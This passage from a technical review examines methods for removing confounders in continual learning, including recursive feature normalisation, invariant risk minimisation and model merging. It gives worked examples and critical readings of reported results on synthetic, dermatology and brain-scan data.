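by least squares and passes on $z_i-\beta_x x_i$. It repeats this for every feature. The part that goes with the label, $\beta_y y_i$, stays in the output.

The regression includes the label because otherwise the confounder's slope would include part of the label's effect. Suppose a feature equals $x+2y$, where $x$ is age and $y$ is the diagnosis. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A regression on age alone gives a slope of $1+2\times0.8=2.6$ instead of 1. Subtracting $2.6x$ leaves $2y-1.6x$, whose covariance with the diagnosis is only 0.72. A regression on both variables gives the correct slope of 1 for age, and subtracting $x$ leaves $2y$, whose covariance with the diagnosis is 2.

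The diagnosis is unknown when the model is in use, but the layer subtracts only the age term, so it needs the patient's age but not the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues calculate that term using the coefficients from training and the new image's metadata. A clinic that does not record the confounder could not use such a model as intended.

### Why a fixed regression goes stale

Lu and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the confounder and label once, from the whole training set, and estimate the rest from each batch. For a single centred confounder, and leaving out the label, this amounts to

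$$\beta_x\approx\frac{\text{average of }xz\text{ in the batch}}{\text{variance of }x\text{ in the training set}}.$$

In continual learning, the confounder's variance is calculated before all the training data has arrived. Suppose the variance of the confounder $x$ was 1 in the first task and is 4 in the second. For a feature equal to $x$, the batch average of the feature times $x$ is then 4. Dividing by the old variance gives a slope of 4 instead of 1, so the layer outputs $x-4x=-3x$, which depends on the confounder three times as strongly as the original feature did.

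The features $z$ of a given image also change as the network trains, so coefficients estimated from earlier features can be wrong for the new ones. Lu and colleagues handle this by re-estimating part of the regression in every batch, but small batches make that estimate noisy.

*A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) trains the coefficients by gradient descent along with the rest of the network, so the method works with any batch size. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, found that the penalty method's results varied a lot between runs and that the strength of the penalty was hard to tune. They instead update the exact least-squares solution as each example arrives.

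### One recursive update by hand

The recursive layer stores two things between examples: the coefficients $\beta=(\beta_x,\beta_y)$ and a matrix $P$, which is the inverse of the sum of $uu^\top$ over past examples, where $u=(x,y)$. For a new example, it computes

$$K=\frac{Pu}{1+u^\top Pu},\qquad e=z-u^\top\beta,$$

and then updates

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta+Ke,\qquad P\leftarrow P-Ku^\top P.$$

Here $e$ is the error of the current regression on the new example, and $K$ determines how much each coefficient changes in response. The store does not grow with the number of patients, and it contains no images.

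Take the feature $z=x+2y$ again, with age $x$ in decades above the average, and $y=1$ for ill patients and $-1$ for healthy ones. Start with $\beta=(0,0)$ and the identity matrix for $P$. The first patient is ill and ten years older than average, so $u=(1,1)$ and $z=3$. Then

$$K=\frac{(1,1)}{1+2}=\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right),\qquad e=3,\qquad \beta=(1,1),\qquad P=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

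The update divides the credit equally between age and illness, since this patient gives no information about which of them raised the feature.

The second patient is the same age but healthy, so $u=(1,-1)$ and $z=-1$. The regression predicts $1-1=0$, so the error is $-1$. With $K=(\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, the new coefficients are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac43)$. Their ratio of 1 to 2 is already correct, and they are too small only because of the starting value of $P$. Shah and colleagues start with a multiple of the identity matrix and report fast convergence for multiples of 10, 100 and 1,000. With a multiple of 100, the coefficients after these two patients would be 0.995 and 1.990.

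For a batch of examples, a matrix version of the same formula does all the updates at once. It does not use a covariance matrix computed in advance, so the layer can keep learning when a new task includes older patients.

However, the recursion does not fully solve the problem of stale coefficients. It gives equal weight to every example it has processed, and it uses the feature values from when each example arrived. If a feature's slope with age changes from 1 to 2 between two equally long tasks with similar patients, the coefficient at the end of the second task will be about 1.5. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recompute the old features in continual learning, but they say the old values are a reliable estimate in practice.

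They also add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $P$, which they say smooths the updates. Its effect depends on which matrix $P$ is, and the paper uses $P$ for both the matrix above and its inverse. Adding $\lambda$ to the matrix above would keep $K$ from shrinking towards zero, so the layer would give more weight to recent data. Adding it to the inverse would damp the updates slightly. In the experiment with brain scans from different years, $\lambda$ was zero, so every past example counted equally.

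### Synthetic images with a known best score

Shah and colleagues first tested the layer on small images with bright blobs. The true feature is $\sigma_A$, the brightness of the blobs on one diagonal, and the confounder is $\sigma_B$, the brightness of a blob off that diagonal. In the first of five stages, both are drawn uniformly from between 3 and 5 for one class and between 4 and 6 for the other. Values between 4 and 5 occur in both classes, so a classifier that uses only the true feature can reach 75% accuracy.

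In the hardest version, the two classes move closer together in $\sigma_A$ and further apart in $\sigma_B$, by 0.125 per class at each stage. By the fifth stage, the true feature has the same distribution in both classes, while the confounder separates them perfectly. At that stage, a classifier that ignores the confounder should score 50%, and one that uses it can score 100%.

The main measure is therefore the distance between a network's accuracy and the best accuracy possible without the confounder, averaged over the stages. The table gives this distance in percentage points for the final network, and the last column gives it for each stage just before the network trains on that stage. BR-Net trains a second network to predict the confounder from the features and trains the main network to make that prediction fail.

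| Training | Distance at the end | Distance on the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28 | 31 |
| BR-Net | 7 | 8 |
| Metadata normalisation, separate network per stage | 13 | 2 |
| Penalty version | 5 | 6 |
| Recursive version | 2 | 2 |

A classifier that made the best use of both features would average about 92% over the five stages, 30 points above the 62.5% possible without the confounder. The ordinary network's distance of 28 points suggests that it used the confounder almost fully.

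ACIL and F-OAL use recursive least squares to prevent forgetting but do not remove confounders. Their distances were 29 and 28 points. Their accuracy on earlier stages hardly changed during later training, so they too retained what they had learned without learning to ignore the confounder. When Shah and colleagues also dimmed the confounding blob in the test images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply, while that of the network with the recursive layer stayed almost constant.

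The recursive layer also worked with small batches in a separate experiment without stages. With two images per batch, accuracy differed from the ideal by 8.1 points using the original metadata normalisation and by 0.3 points using the recursive version. With 1,024 images per batch, both were within one point of the ideal.

These images suit a linear method, because a brighter blob raises the pixel values in proportion. In a second synthetic sequence, the confounding blob also moves across the image over four stages. The ideal accuracy is 75% throughout, and a classifier that uses both features can reach 87.5%. The ordinary network ended 12.4 points from the ideal and the recursive version 4.6. On the next, unseen stage, they were 25.0 and 23.8 points away. Neither could be more than 12.5 points above the ideal, so both must have been below it and close to guessing. Removing the confounder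 at its old position did little to prepare the network for its new position.

### Skin lesions and brain scans

Real images have no known ideal score, so Shah and colleagues measure how strongly the features depend on the confounder. They use the squared distance correlation, which is zero when the features and the confounder are independent and, unlike ordinary correlation, also detects nonlinear dependence.

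Their first medical experiment uses HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. Age affects both the appearance of skin and the likely diagnosis. They divided the photographs into five stages, each dominated by a different age group, and trained a vision transformer. They tested three versions of the model, all with the recursive layer after the last hidden layer. Two versions also had it in each of the twelve blocks, either after the attention step or at the end of the block.

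| Training | Accuracy (%) | Dependence on age | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 71.0 | 0.086 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| BR-Net | 72.5 | 0.054 | −2.1 | 55.9 |
| Penalty version | 67.5 | 0.260 | 7.1 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, last hidden layer | 69.2 | 0.048 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Recursive, also after attention | 55.0 | 0.093 | −2.7 | 41.3 |
| Recursive, also after each block | 52.9 | 0.074 | 5.7 | 33.6 |
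| LWF | 73.6 | 0.051 | 3.9 | 52.8 |
| LWF and recursive, last hidden layer | 71.9 | 0.035 | 13.5 | 44.3 |
| PackNet | 68.5 | 0.047 | 5.4 | 49.7 |

With the recursive layer in the last position, dependence on age fell by almost half and accuracy fell by less than two points. But LWF and PackNet, which don't use the recorded age, showed about as little dependence. Combining LWF with the recursive layer gave the lowest dependence.

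The improvement in backward transfer that Shah and colleagues emphasise is less favourable than it seems. Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on a stage after later training. The recursive network gained about ten points more from later stages than the ordinary one but still ended slightly less accurate, so it must have been much less accurate on most stages just after training on them. Its forward transfer was also eleven points lower. The gain varied so much between stages (a standard deviation of 21 points) that one or two stages could account for most of it.

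The second experiment uses 3,880 brain scans from 573 participants in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. The stages follow the year of the scan, and the confounders are age and sex. The recursive layer lowered the dependence on age and sex from 0.25 to 0.09 for people with Alzheimer's, from 0.20 to 0.08 for people with mild impairment, and from 0.20 to 0.05 for healthy participants. The penalty version achieved similar values for healthy participants and people with mild impairment, but the value for people with Alzheimer's was still 0.24. Average accuracy was slightly higher without the recursive layer.

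In the first of these stages, only six of the 357 scans are from people with Alzheimer's. Any estimate of how age affects the features in that group must rely mainly on later stages, or on the assumption that age has the same effect in everyone.

### Is a linear correction enough?

A linear regression can leave a strong dependence in place. Suppose a feature equals $x^2$, where $x$ is a patient's age minus the average age, so the feature is high for both the youngest and the oldest patients. If ages are distributed symmetrically around the average, the regression slope is zero and the layer removes nothing. The layer would also fail to correct for a scanner that makes a feature noisier without changing its average.

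Shah and colleagues reply that the layer does not assume a linear effect on the image, because it operates on features that are already non-linear functions of the pixels. They argue that inserting it at several depths can remove non-linear confounding overall. This is plausible but unproven, and the skin-lesion results count against it. Adding the layer to every block left more dependence on age than using it once, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. In the small convolutional network for the synthetic images, however, inserting the layer after every convolution and after the last hidden layer gave the best compromise.

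There is a better argument for correcting the last hidden layer. If the output is a weighted sum of the corrected features and the coefficients are accurate, the output has no linear relation to age among patients with the same diagnosis. Nonlinear relations can remain, so the squared distance correlation is a useful check for them.

### Confounders that are related to the label

Including the label in the regression protects the true signal only if the confounder and the label vary separately. In the worked example, the healthy older patient made it possible to separate age from illness. If all the older patients are ill and all the younger ones healthy, with ages exactly ten years above or below average, then $x=y$ for everyone. The feature then equals $3x$, and the regression coefficients approach $(1.5,1.5)$. The layer subtracts half of the feature instead of the third that comes from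 age, and the remainder still predicts age perfectly.

Even that division depends on the units. With age in years instead of decades, the same calculation attributes 2.97 of the 3 units to age and 0.03 to illness, so the layer removes almost everything. Regression fails on a fully confounded task for the same reason as balancing, but the failure is harder to notice because the layer still produces an answer.

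A related problem arises when each task comes from a single hospital. The first hospital's features come from an early state of the network and the second's from a later state, so the recursion cannot separate the effect of changing hospitals from the effect of changes in the network.

When removing the confounder lowers accuracy, Shah and colleagues argue that a more accurate model is not necessarily better, since it may be using the confounder. They can support this on the synthetic images, where the ideal score is known. On the medical images, accuracy could equally have fallen because the model lost true signal. The transformer with extra layers after attention lost 16 points even though its features depended on age slightly more than before, so reduced reliance on age cannot explain that loss. A test set with the same age distribution for every diagnosis would help to explain the other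 drops in accuracy.

A third medical experiment, which had no sequence of tasks, shows how much the choice of confounder matters. Shah and colleagues trained a network to distinguish boys from girls using brain scans taken at age nine or ten. They treated stage of puberty as the confounder because girls had higher puberty scores. The recursive layer lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.1%, but it also reduced the difference in accuracy between the sexes from 2.9 points to 0.2 and the dependence on puberty among girls from 0.022 to 0.009.

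But sex influences when puberty starts, not the reverse, so puberty is a step between sex and the brain rather than a common cause of both. Adjusting for it removes part of the difference that the network is supposed to detect. The network with the layer no longer relied on the cerebellum, which Shah and colleagues take as further evidence of success because puberty affects that region most. They also note that researchers have linked the cerebellum to sex differences before adolescence. Whether ignoring the cerebellum is an improvement depends on whether the model should recognise sex from any difference or only from those unrelated to puberty.

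### Errors and gaps in the record

The puberty scores in that experiment are self-assessed, so they contain errors, which make a regression underestimate the confounder's effect. If a fifth of the variance in a recorded score is random error, the slope from a regression on that score alone is only 80% of the true slope, and a fifth of the effect stays in the feature. In balancing, a wrong score puts an image in the wrong cell. This does the most damage in rare cells, where a few misplaced images can make up much of the content.

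*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) points out that the group labels needed for balancing are often unknown or difficult to obtain. For example, a hospital may have every patient's age on file but no record of the watermark, ruler or pen mark in the corner of the photograph that a network has learned to use.

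## Finding the true rule when the confounder is unknown

A hospital that never recorded the pen marks cannot balance them across a buffer or subtract their effect. But it may have photographs from several clinics. If one dermatologist circles suspicious moles and another doesn't, pen marks will correlate with melanoma only in the first dermatologist's photographs, while an irregular border will correlate with melanoma in both sets. A relation that holds in every task is more likely to be causal than one that holds only in some.

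A husky is still a husky when it moves from snow to grass, so the relation between the animal's appearance and its label stays stable while the background changes. Statisticians call the search for such stable relations invariant causal prediction. It compares data sets, called "environments", in which the label depends on its causes in the same way while other things vary. In continual learning, each task can serve as an environment. Stability is evidence of causation but not proof, because a feature's relation to the label can hold in every task so far and change in the next.

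### The objective of invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a way of training neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They divide the network into a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a classifier $w$ on top of it. The features count as invariant if one classifier is optimal for them in every environment at once. In terms of probabilities, the average label for given feature values $h$ must be the same in any two environments $e$ and $e'$ where those values occur:

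$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h].$$

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the solution with the lowest total error among those that satisfy this condition. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem hard to solve. A simpler version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at $w=1$ and adds a penalty:

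$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

If the slope inside the penalty is nonzero, scaling the network's output up or down would reduce its loss in environment $e$, so the classifier is not optimal there.

*Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) uses an example with coloured digits. A model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test examples. Ordinary training relies on colour because it predicts the training labels correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 75% for shape.

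Suppose the network outputs $m$ for one colour and $-m$ for the other. Over both environments together, the loss is lowest at $m=\log(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$. If the colour agrees with the label in a share $p_e$ of the examples, the slope in the penalty is

$$m\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-p_e\right),$$

which is about $+0.087$ in the first environment and $-0.087$ in the second. The network is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second. A rule based on shape has its lowest loss at $m=\log 3\approx1.10$ in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

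The penalty changes the outcome only if its weight, $\lambda$, is large. The average loss is 0.42 for the colour rule and 0.56 for the shape rule. The squared slope is about 0.0075, so the shape rule has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Javed and colleagues tried values from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

### Why IRM needs several environments at once

If the penalty is computed on a mixture of examples from both environments, the two slopes in this example cancel and the colour rule passes. It also passes in either environment alone, with $m=\log4\approx1.39$ in the first and $m=\log9\approx2.20$ in the second. Only a comparison between the environments reveals the problem, so the learner needs examples from both at the same time and has to know which examples come from the same environment.

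In continual learning, the model loses access to old examples unless a replay buffer stores some of them. If the buffer also records which task each example came from, the tasks can serve as environments for IRM. Lesort used replayed images this way, but IRM still did badly when all the images had coloured squares.

A likely reason is that IRM's condition adds nothing when the true rule makes no errors. Any rule that makes no errors in any task is optimal in every task, so it satisfies the condition. On the disjoint ConCon tasks, "positive if any confounder is present" is such a rule, and the condition does not favour the true rule over it. A rule that assigns a class to each of Lesort's twenty colours also satisfies the condition, provided that no colour indicates different classes in different tasks. On the strict tasks, the condition excludes the individual shortcuts, but joint training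 already excludes them by requiring one rule to get all the tasks right. IRM can improve on joint training only when the labels or the true features are noisy, as with the coloured digits.

### Discarding features whose weights keep changing

Javed and colleagues found a way to compare environments without storing examples. Their model computes a weighted sum of features that are either present or absent, and it trains on one example at a time. A feature's weight settles if the feature's relation to the label is stable, and keeps moving if that relation changes. In the digits example, the best weight for a digit's shape stays at $\pm1.10$, while the best weight for a colour moves between $\pm1.39$ and $\pm2.20$.

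For each feature $i$, the method keeps a running mean $u_i$ of the weight $w_i$ and a running variance $v_i$. Whenever the feature is present, it updates them by

$$u_i\leftarrow\alpha u_i+(1-\alpha)w_i,\qquad v_i\leftarrow\beta v_i+(1-\beta)(w_i-u_i)(w_i-u_i^{\text{old}}),$$

with $\alpha=0.999$ and $\beta=0.9999$. When the feature is absent, both values stay as they are. After a long warm-up, the method starts to fade out the features with above-average variance. It multiplies each feature by a mask between 0 and 1, which is a sigmoid function of a number $g_i$, and at regular intervals it applies

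$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{v_i-\bar v}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance over all features. The method doesn't need to know the confounder, the tasks or when one task gives way to another. It does assume that the confounder's relation to the label changes during training and that the true feature's relation doesn't.

The model trained on a long stream of digits in which colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, with occasional switches between the two. The researchers then stopped training and tested it with the colours mostly reversed. Accuracy in per cent was:

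| Training | Colours as in training | Colours mostly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM on the latest example only | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM with a replay buffer of 500,000 examples | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM with known environments | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Weight variance | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The new method did as well as IRM with known environments, and 75% is the best possible score without using colour. The replay buffer failed because it mixed examples from both conditions without recording which condition each came from. When Javed and colleagues shuffled the stored examples before computing the variances, the variances no longer singled out colour. The order of the data, which causes forgetting, can therefore also help a learner identify a confounder.

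This was an easy test because the model received the digit's identity and colour as separate, ready-made inputs. It also encountered many changes in the relation. With a 0.01% chance of a switch at each step, a million steps contain about a hundred switches between the same two conditions, whereas each task in ConCon comes only once.

The linear model of strict tasks shows why that matters. If each confounder equals the label in its own task, it is as easy to learn as the true feature. Each task then moves the weight on the true feature half of the remaining distance to 1, so the weight is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 after each of the first four tasks. The weight on the second confounder is 0, 0.25, 0 and 0. The true feature's weight has the higher variance, 0.028 compared with 0.012. A learner that discarded unstable features at this point would discard the true one, because its weight is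 still growing. A longer warm-up would solve this, but only if the sequence is long enough.

Because the rule compares each feature's variance with the average, it also lowers the masks of above-average features when no feature is spurious, unless all the variances are equal.

### From ready-made features to images

For images, Javed and colleagues combined the method with "perturbations with backtracking", a random search for better features. They changed a few weights in the network, let the last layer adapt, and kept the change if either the loss or the sum of the variances fell. They used the same digits and labels as before, but the share of digits whose colour agreed with the label now varied between 76% and 99%.

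The network reached 68.8% accuracy with the colours as in training and 68.7% with the colours mostly reversed. Of two IRM versions, the one that did better on the reversed colours scored 64.8% and 63.9% in the same two conditions. Neither network relied much on colour, although both fell short of 75%.

These results don't yet demonstrate learning from a stream. To save time, the researchers estimated the variances from two batches of data separated by the strength of the colour correlation, which an online learner would not know. They compared this estimate with the online one for 100 changes to the network and found a correlation of 0.91. That suggests the online version could work, but the search would be slow because the last layer must readjust after every change. They say the method's main limitation is that random search is inefficient in large networks.

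### Replacing old data with a distribution over weights

Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep IRM's constraint but replace the old environments with a summary of what the network learned from them. Instead of a single value for each weight, their network has a probability distribution $q$ over the weights. The distribution from the previous environment becomes the starting assumption for the next:

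$$q_t=\arg\min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[\text{loss on task } t\bigr]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. The method adds the condition that the classifier be optimal for its features. It solves the combined problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each environment its own copy of the classifier and repeatedly pulls the copies together. When the environments arrive in sequence, the method can combine the current classifier only with what remains from the previous ones.

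Alesiani and colleagues justify the divergence by noting that it is infinite if $q_t$ gives any probability to weights that $q_{t-1}$ ruled out. Each step should therefore leave only weights that were acceptable in all environments so far. However, their implementation uses normal distributions, which never rule out weights completely, so the argument does not guarantee this result for the method they tested.

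With normal distributions, the divergence contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

for each weight, where $\mu$ is its mean and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ its old standard deviation. This is a spring like the one in EWC. It is stiffest where $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is small, so it can preserve a confidently learned shortcut in the same way.

### What continual IRM achieved

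The experiments again used coloured digits, this time with even and odd numbers as the two classes. A quarter of the labels were wrong. The colour agreed with the recorded label in 80–90% of training images and in 10% of test images. The models were trained on two environments in sequence. On the test images, ordinary training, IRM, EWC and the other existing methods scored between 9.9% and 24.9%, while the three new variants scored 27.9%, 29.6% and 46.0%.

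Alesiani and colleagues conclude that their models do not rely exclusively on colour. That seems right, but the models had not learned the true rule either. On this test, guessing would score 50% and using shape would score 75%. The variant that scored 46.0% on the test images appears to have scored only 51.4% on the training images, so it may have learned very little about either feature.

The best score fell from 46.0% after two environments to 31.0% after ten, even though more environments should make the unstable feature easier to identify. The researchers also chose settings by performance on the test environment, which tends to inflate the reported scores. A continual learner does not have that data in advance.

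The method did much better when it had all the data at once. In a separate experiment with two environments and 50,000 images, a variational version of IRM reached 66.6% on the reversed colours and ordinary IRMv1 reached 67.5%. The training sets differ in size, so the comparison with the sequential results is rough, but it suggests that the summary of past environments loses most of the information IRM needs.

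They also tried splitting a single environment into several, using an existing method that divides the data automatically. With 50,000 images in which colour matched the label 90% of the time, this raised IRMv1's accuracy on reversed colours from 9.7% to 67.2%. With 1,000 images, it did not help (accuracy was 13.5% without the split and 12.7% with it). The split works by putting more of the wrongly coloured digits in one part than in the other. A fully confounded task has no such digits, so colour would predict the label perfectly in both parts however the images were divided.

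### Confounders that look stable and true features that disappear

No method that looks for changes in a feature's relation to the label can detect a confounder whose relation to the label never changes. Javed and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the agreement between colour and label at 85% throughout training. Their image network then scored 84.0% when the colours were assigned as in training and 14.0% when they were mostly reversed.

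Lesort pointed out that true features can also be missing from some tasks. For example, a batch of photographs might show every car and bike from directly above, which hides their usual outlines. In principle, neither IRM's condition nor the method of Javed and colleagues would discard the outline for that reason. IRM compares feature values only where they occur in both environments, and the running variance doesn't change while a feature is absent. Neither Javed and colleagues nor Alesiani and colleagues tested a true feature that was missing from some tasks.

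The same leniency also admits disjoint confounders. If snow appears only in the first task, and only with huskies, then it always predicts "husky", and its relation to the label is as stable as that of an outline visible in only one task. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two, so the learner would need a picture of another animal in snow or some prior knowledge about animals to tell them apart.

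### Fewer environments than spurious features

Even confounders that do change can go undetected if there are too many of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The true features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ follow normal distributions:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

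The values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The learner receives a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the true features if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, it also uses spurious ones.

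An example with two tasks shows how spurious features get past the constraint. Let snow have a mean of $2y$ in the first task and 0 in the second, and let watermarks have a mean of 0 in the first and $2y$ in the second. All variances are 1. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does. It has a mean of $2y$ and a variance of 2 in both tasks, so the same classifier is optimal for it in both. Add a true feature with a mean of $y$ and a variance of 1, and three rules satisfy IRM's constraint:

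| Rule | Training tasks | Unconfounded data | One confounder reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the confounders only | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| True feature and sum | 96% | 72% | 28% |

IRM selects the last rule because it has the lowest training error. In the rightmost column, snow has a mean of $-2y$ and watermarks have a mean of 0. A third task in which neither confounder was informative would show that the sum is not the true rule, since the sum would be unrelated to the label in that task.

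In continual confounding, though, the third task usually has its own confounder. The sum of all three confounders then has a mean of $2y$ and a variance of 3 in every task, so the constraint again fails to exclude it. If every task adds a confounder, the number of environments never exceeds the number of spurious features. The harm shrinks over time because each added confounder adds noise to the sum. With ten tasks and ten confounders, the corresponding rule would reach 80% accuracy on unconfounded data, close to the 84% that the true feature reaches.

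The confounders reduce the training error in this example only because the true feature is noisy. On the strict ConCon tasks, the true rule makes no errors, so combining it with the confounders cannot reduce the error further. The limit matters more for medical images or natural photographs, where the visible evidence rarely determines the label.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more serious problem for networks that can compute any function of the input. They constructed a predictor that uses only the true features on almost all the training data. On inputs unlike those in any training environment, it also uses the spurious features, as an ordinary network would. The share of training data on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features, so its penalty is close to zero. If the spurious correlations are strong enough and reverse in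 a new environment, it can be wrong more than 95% of the time.

This shows that the IRMv1 objective can't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training will find one. To rule it out, the training environments would have to cover most of the conditions in which the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should also do well in that case.

### Treating the task as a source of bias

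Several continual learning methods use causal ideas but don't look for relations that hold in every task. A search found no method from 2025 or 2026 tested on ConCon, but it was too limited to rule one out.

In *CafeBoost*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2023) use a causal framework to describe "task-induced bias", which comes from dividing the data into tasks. They claim that two mechanisms naturally reduce this bias when the model knows which task an image belongs to, or when the labels stay the same across tasks. Class-incremental learning lacks both mechanisms because each task contains different classes, so *CafeBoost* introduces a causal intervention to remove the bias. In an appendix, they report that *CafeBoost* also raised accuracy on ImageNet split into 25 tasks.

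Task-induced bias and continual confounding must be different problems. Task-induced bias should be smaller when every task has the same labels, but networks still learned the shortcuts in ConCon, which uses the same two labels in every task. Higher accuracy on an ordinary class-incremental test does not show that a network has stopped using a confounder.

*Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also deals with tasks that bring new classes. Its method, CPNS, adapts a causal measure called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is sufficient for a class if its presence would produce the label, and necessary if the label would change without it. CPNS estimates these effects by intervening on the network's features, using nearby examples of particular classes, both within a task and between tasks.

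Such interventions can separate two features only if some examples have one without the other. If every car in a task is red and every bike is white, replacing a car's features with those of nearby bikes changes colour and shape together. The label changes too, so colour looks as necessary as shape. When tasks arrive strictly in sequence, examples from other tasks could separate colour from shape, provided the network's features still represent shape.

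### When the rule is known but the concepts are not

In some applications, people know the rule in advance, and the model only has to learn to recognise the concepts in the rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) studies sequences of such tasks. The model translates an image into high-level concepts, then applies the given rules to them to deduce the answer. Different tasks use different rules but often share concepts, whose meaning stays the same.

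The model can still get the right answer with the wrong concepts, which the paper calls a reasoning shortcut. Suppose it has to add two handwritten digits, and the first task contains only pairs of a 1 and a 2. A model that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 still answers 3 every time. It fails when a later task shows two 1s. Its knowledge of addition and its reasoning were both correct, but the first task didn't determine what the digits meant. This has the same structure as a confounded task, where several rules fit and a later task shows which were wrong.

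The paper's method, COOL, tries to learn good concepts and then rehearses them so that later training doesn't change their meaning. In the digits example, replaying only the answers would not be enough, because the swapped reading gives correct answers on all the stored pairs. Rehearsing concepts helps only if they were learned correctly, since otherwise it preserves the mistake. On three new benchmarks, COOL kept its performance high on sequences where other strategies failed.

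ConCon tests almost the reverse of the reasoning shortcuts tested by those benchmarks. Busch and colleagues gave their neuro-symbolic model reliable descriptions of the objects but not the rule, and the rule it learned used the confounders. If they had also told it from the start that a positive scene needs a sphere and a small cube, colour could not have entered the rule. Colour could still have entered the concepts if the model had to learn them during the confounded tasks. For example, it could have learned to classify any blue object as a sphere.

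### Merging models with different shortcuts

If separate models learn different shortcuts but share a true rule, averaging their weights might weaken the shortcuts and preserve the rule. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested a similar idea in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, then trained it further on the same photographs, half of which now had a small patch that indicated the class. One task used a coloured patch in the top left corner, and another used grey noise in the bottom right.

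The merged network has the weights

$$\theta(\alpha)=\alpha\,\theta_2+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two networks. In parallel training, both networks start from the same pre-trained one and each learns one task. In incremental training, the second network continues from the first. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, before merging and halfway between the two networks ($\alpha=0.5$):

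| Test images | First network | Merged, incremental | Merged, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, used in the first task only | 98.6 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Coloured patch, used in both tasks | 98.5 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| No patch (networks trained on different patches) | 60.9 | 62.4 | 60.9 |

When only one of the two networks had learned the coloured patch, the merged network gained 4 points from it after parallel training but 17 after incremental training. When both had learned the same patch, merging preserved their reliance on it. Averaging can therefore weaken the effect of a confounder that changes between tasks, but it can't remove one that stays the same in every task.

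The researchers see the loss of task-specific knowledge mainly as a danger, because merging doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a useful skill that only one task teaches. More of the dependence on the coloured patches remained in a second experiment, where the shared pre-training used only a third of the photographs and each of the two later tasks added another third, along with its patches. At the halfway point, the coloured patch raised accuracy by 28 points after incremental training and by 12 after parallel training.

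The confounders changed between tasks in this experiment, but the tasks were not fully confounded. Half of the training images had no patch, and the networks already recognised the objects before they saw any patches. The merged network could therefore return to what it had learned without the shortcut. On ConCon, each network would learn only from confounded images, and merging cannot recover a true rule that none of the networks has learned.

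Merging networks could help if each has learned a little of the true rule, but accuracy may rise slowly as more are merged. In the linear model where confounders are twice as large as the true feature, a model trained on any single task has a weight of 0.2 on the true feature and 0.4 on that task's confounder. Averaging $T$ such models leaves the true weight at 0.2 and reduces each confounder's weight to $0.4/T$. Accuracy on unconfounded data is 50% with three tasks, 87% with twenty and 99% with a hundred. A single model trained on the strict tasks in order reaches 100% after four. The merged model has the same accuracy on disjoint tasks, because each of its parts is trained on only one task and is never exposed to the other confounders.
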